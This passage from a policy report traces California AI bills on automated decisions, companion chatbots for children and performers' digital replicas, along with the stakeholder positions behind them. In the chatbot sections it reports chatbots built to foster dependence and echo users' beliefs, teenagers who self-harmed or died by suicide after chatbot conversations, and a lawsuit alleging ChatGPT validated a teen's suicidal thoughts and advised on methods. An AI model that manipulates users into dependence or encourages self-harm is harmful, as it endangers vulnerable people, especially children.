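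SEIU and TechEquity thought the same bill would cover too few systems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It covered decisions about "access to, or approval for" services and opportunities, and TechEquity warned that companies would read this to exclude performance management and insurance rates. The bill also exempted tools that perform "narrow procedural tasks" or "enhance human activities". Padilla took these exemptions from the European Union's AI Act. TechEquity replied that they made sense in Europe because the rest of that law, and other European rules, covered much more.

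SEIU also listed a "two-tiered standard for discrimination" among its concerns, nearly the same phrase Google had used against AB 2930. SEIU didn't explain the phrase. Given its other complaints, it probably feared that software would be held to an easier standard than people, whereas Google feared that software would be held to a harsher one.

Staff agreed with some of labor's criticism of SB 420. The bill let companies avoid a lawsuit by fixing a violation within 45 days, even an intentional one, which staff called a "perverse incentive" to ignore the law until caught. Padilla agreed to make the bill stricter in other ways, including by requiring assessments within two years for systems already on the market. The amendments to AB 1018 and SB 7, by contrast, mostly reduced companies' duties. SB 420 had reached the Assembly's privacy committee by July 2025.

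### What became of the bills

AB 2930 died in 2024 without a Senate floor vote. AB 1018 passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025, but Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan paused it that September to allow more talks with interested groups and the governor's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

The bill's cost to the state was also in dispute. That May, the technology department had reported that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, a finding that CalMatters (2025) said contradicted historical evidence. Bauer-Kahan said the cost estimates surprised her, since state agencies apparently made little use of such systems.

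She revived the bill in a much narrower form in August 2026, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) by the Orange County Business Council, an opponent of the bill. According to the legislature's summaries, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, by August 28 the bill required developers to give deployers instructions for using a system. Deployers had to provide an explanation and an appeal only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a materially worse price. The bill no longer required systems to be assessed for bias.

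The final text kept the notices and appeals and dropped the evaluations, which was close to the opposite of what CalChamber's coalition had proposed in 2025. In its letter, the coalition had called notices and appeals unnecessary to a bill about evaluations and had offered self-assessments in place of audits. Dropping the evaluations also removed the remedy that the sponsors' evidence on lending and health care best supported.

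AB 1018 was ready for a final Senate vote on August 30, one day before the session ended. CalMatters records no later action, and *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, does not include it among the main AI bills passed. So the bill appears to have died on the Senate floor, as AB 2930 had.

SB 7 passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 7*. McNerney tried again with SB 947, which the labor federation and the Teamsters union sponsored. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced that Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

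The new law is narrower than SB 7 and covers only discipline and dismissal. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state had banned employers from relying solely on automated systems for these decisions. An employer may still rely primarily on such a system if a person corroborates its output, but must then tell the worker about the system and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. The law's effect will depend largely on how thorough the human check has to be.

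CalChamber opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It did so even though the bill left out hiring, which removed the problem of the 100 applicants.

Labor also had influence outside the committee. Union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven of them (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027.

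## Children's advocates, performers and free-speech objections

Common Sense Media has asked California to stop chatbots from manipulating or harming children, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA has asked it to make companies get permission before using AI to imitate a performer. Both limits can restrict speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation defends free speech but did not oppose every bill.

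Common Sense Media is a nonprofit funded by foundations, donors and companies that license its ratings. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, including actors, broadcasters and recording artists. It negotiates their contracts with studios, so it can seek limits on digital replicas through bargaining as well as legislation. EFF has more than 30,000 members and relies mostly on individual donors. Its lawyers often challenge laws that restrict speech online, so legislators have reason to take its constitutional objections seriously.

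### The case that chatbots foster dependence

In its letter on SB 243, Common Sense Media argued that companies design companion chatbots to be addictive. It said the chatbots are always available, give users their full attention and echo users' beliefs, which real relationships cannot do. The group thought this would especially tempt people with unmet social or emotional needs. It added that children who rely on chatbots get no practice in handling conflict, hearing other views or putting effort into a relationship.

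The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics focused on rewards given at unpredictable intervals. It wrote that other digital products had long used them to keep people engaged, often at the expense of their mental health. The April 2025 version of SB 243 required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent such rewards.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself while using chatbots on Character.AI, and a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after months of conversations with one. Staff also quoted a 2024 OpenAI report that said some test users seemed to be forming a bond with its model. OpenAI wrote that these cases appeared benign but needed more study, and that such bonds might help lonely people. The two teenagers' cases show how badly a conversation with a chatbot can go, but not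 how often chatbots cause dependence or how many of the teenagers who rely on them were already isolated.

Common Sense Media and its allies later offered figures showing that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). About a third of users reported negative experiences, such as discomfort with a chatbot's behavior. The figures show that use is widespread, but they do not measure dependence.

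### EFF's First Amendment argument

EFF's argument depends on how courts classify limits on speech. Committee staff explained that a limit is content neutral if its purpose is unrelated to the content of the speech. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such limits, so the law must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest but need not be the least restrictive option.

A limit on speech is content based if officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone broke the law. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such limits, presuming them unconstitutional unless the government shows that they use the least restrictive means to achieve a compelling purpose. Staff also described an easier test for laws that make businesses disclose information. These laws generally survive if they directly advance a substantial government interest.

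EFF argued that SB 243 would face strict scrutiny and fail that test. It objected first to the ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify government intervention, especially since the ban covered adults as well as children.

The bill also required operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. EFF accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but objected that this duty depended on the subject of the conversation and that operators could not tell what protocol would be enough to avoid penalties. Finally, EFF called a required warning that chatbots may not suit some minors overbroad, because it assumed that all companion chatbots are risky.

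The claim that the rules depend on content is most convincing for the suicide protocol. It is weaker for rewards, because an official could check whether rewards arrive at irregular intervals without judging what the messages say. On the warning, the passage staff quoted from EFF's letter doesn't address the more lenient test for commercial disclosures. Staff did not say which test they expected a court to apply, but they noted that three earlier California laws on social media and children's online services were in litigation and that courts had blocked two of them.

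TechNet and CalChamber's coalition objected instead that the definition of a companion chatbot would cover general-purpose AI models, which it said didn't need to keep reminding people that they weren't human. A narrower definition would have resolved that objection, but EFF's objections would apply even to a bill that covered only apps sold as virtual partners.

The coalition's position became harder to defend in August 2025, when news broke of a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. The suit alleges that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, validated his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods.

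### What was left of SB 243

The committee had passed SB 243 by 12 votes to none in April, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025). Amendments in the Assembly then narrowed it considerably:

| Provision | April 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both | Removed |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For all users, at the start and every three hours | When a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours by default for known minors |
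| Suicide and self-harm | Protocol for responding to users | Protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
| Sexually explicit content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Outside audits | Regular | None |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed | Allowed |

Common Sense Media supported the bill in April, but neither it nor the pediatricians' group is on the September list of supporters. Their absence doesn't prove that either group formally withdrew its support. After Newsom signed the bill, though, Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, called it "heavily watered down" and "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

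EFF remained on the list of opponents. Staff still quoted its April letter, including its objection to the ban on unpredictable rewards, which amendments had removed from the bill. Its other two objections, to the warning about minors and the open-ended wording of the suicide protocol, still applied. EFF may have stayed opposed for those reasons, or it may not have sent a new letter.

### AB 1064 and the fear of a ban

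SB 243 let companies offer companion chatbots to children under certain conditions. AB 1064, as the committee received it in July 2025, would have banned some products for children, including chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, create a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behavior. The bill also covered systems that assess children's emotions or give them social scores. Later legislative documents list Common Sense Media as the bill's sponsor.

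An industry coalition that included CCIA welcomed earlier amendments but stayed opposed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It objected to a ban on knowingly or recklessly training these products on children's personal information without consent. The coalition wrote that developers gather public web pages in bulk and cannot review each item, and that those pages almost certainly contain information about people under 18. It feared that bulk collection alone might count as "reckless".

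Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the limits on training. She also narrowed a clause on collecting images of children's faces without a parent's consent. The clause would now apply only when a developer "knows" that an image shows a child, no longer when the developer reasonably should know. Staff wrote that she made both changes in response to the coalition's concerns.

The first change was a substantial loss for Common Sense Media, which had listed consent for training among the bill's key features in a joint letter with Fairplay, another children's advocacy group. The second change gave developers a reason not to check whose faces they were collecting. The committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 1, and the industry groups continued to oppose it.

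By September the bill covered only companion chatbots. A company could not offer one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior, such as encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual conversations or putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. The coalition replied that no general-purpose model could meet this standard. A chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss advice to a child who had not mentioned having an eating disorder. The coalition also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks if Santa is real.

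The accuracy clause, read literally, could have covered even the Santa example. The larger problem was that the bill's standard was what a chatbot might do, however careful its operator had been, and almost any chatbot can foreseeably give a bad answer at some point.

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. That same day, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed SB 243 among the bills he had signed. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. The coalition had made almost the same argument, though he could have reached it independently. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Newsom promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

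### Common Sense Media's agreement with OpenAI

After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI planned competing ballot measures. OpenAI's mostly reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's added bans on children using certain AI systems, according to CalMatters. On January 9, 2026, the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 months earlier, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

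The joint measure would have required age checks, parental controls and independent audits, and barred chatbots from making children emotionally dependent. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the Attorney General would enforce it but did not mention a right for families to sue, which AB 1064 had included.

Several advocacy groups signed an open letter arguing that the measure would shield AI companies from liability, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. One critic told LAist that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it later, however quickly the technology developed. Common Sense Media met opposing groups in February, the entry reports, and the measure then went on hold while the organizations involved tried to negotiate with the legislature instead.

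The Legislature already had two nearly identical bills, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 2023 and Senator Padilla's SB 1119. The June version of AB 2023 required operators to assess risks to children every year, undergo independent audits and provide parental controls. If a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, the operator had to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours. Default settings limited a child to one hour in a single conversation and two hours a day. Children who suffered harm could sue.

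Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026) endorsed both bills. However, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists neither Common Sense Media nor EFF among AB 2023's supporters or opponents. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill on narrower grounds than in 2025. In the passage staff quoted, the opponents objected that the bill sometimes referred to "users" instead of "children", so some duties might extend to adults.

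Staff were fairly confident that AB 2023 could survive a First Amendment challenge. They treated its required notices and advertising limits as rules on commercial speech and thought the state's interest in protecting children justified them. But they did not analyze the bill's limits on what a chatbot could say to a child about subjects like self-harm, drugs or disordered eating. EFF's argument about content applies most directly to those limits.

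The committee passed AB 2023 by 13 votes to none in June 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that the bill moved to the Senate's inactive file on August 30 at Padilla's request. The Assembly passed SB 1119 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 10 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine.

OpenAI supported the new law after helping to negotiate it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks, and that Anthropic won an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. The law makes companies liable if they fail to take "reasonable measures" against several kinds of harmful output. This standard is easier to meet than AB 1064's, which may help explain why OpenAI could accept it.

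Children's advocates were also divided. Encode supported SB 1119 when the Senate's privacy committee considered it, and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it, according to the California Legislature (2026).

EFF did ask Newsom to veto another children's bill, AB 1709 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The bill requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. EFF thought the definition was so broad that the law would work as a complete ban. EFF is therefore willing to fight restrictions that apply only to minors, which makes its absence from the lists on AB 1064 and AB 2023 harder to explain.

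### Performers and consent

SAG-AFTRA's two bills of 2024 were about permission to use digital replicas of performers. A company with a replica of an actor can use it for work the actor would otherwise have done in person. The actor may have agreed to this in a broadly worded contract, without knowing how the company would use the replica or having the bargaining power to refuse. The union therefore argues that such consent should count only if it is informed.

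AB 2602 applies this principle to living performers. As enacted, it makes a contract term unenforceable if the term meets three conditions:

- It lets a replica replace work that the performer would have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

Because all three conditions must apply, an actor with a lawyer can still sign away broad rights. EFF's argument against SB 243 would be hard to apply to AB 2602, which only determines which agreements courts will enforce. The bill doesn't stop anyone from using a replica in a film if the performer has properly agreed.

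AB 1836 raises a harder problem because dead performers can't negotiate. The law requires anyone who uses a dead performer's replica in a film, show or sound recording to first get consent, which heirs or other rights holders can give. Violators owe at least $10,000. Unlike AB 2602, the law binds people who never had a contract with the performer, and it restricts creative works directly. These differences probably explain why EFF, the technology associations and the film studios objected to AB 1836 in the Assembly, while AB 2602 met little resistance.

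The final law exempts news, criticism, satire, parody, documentaries and biographical works, among other uses. These exemptions protect much of the speech that a ban on replicas would threaten. They may also require a court to examine a work's content to decide whether it qualifies, which can lead to strict scrutiny. Newsom signed both bills in September 2024.

SAG-AFTRA and EFF also disagreed over AB 412, a Bauer-Kahan bill that would require developers of generative AI to help copyright owners find out whether their works were used in training. SAG-AFTRA supported it. EFF argued that small developers could not trace the ownership of everything in their training data, so the bill would favor the largest companies. The Assembly passed AB 412 in 2025, but that July it became a two-year bill, which postponed its Senate policy hearings until at least 2026.
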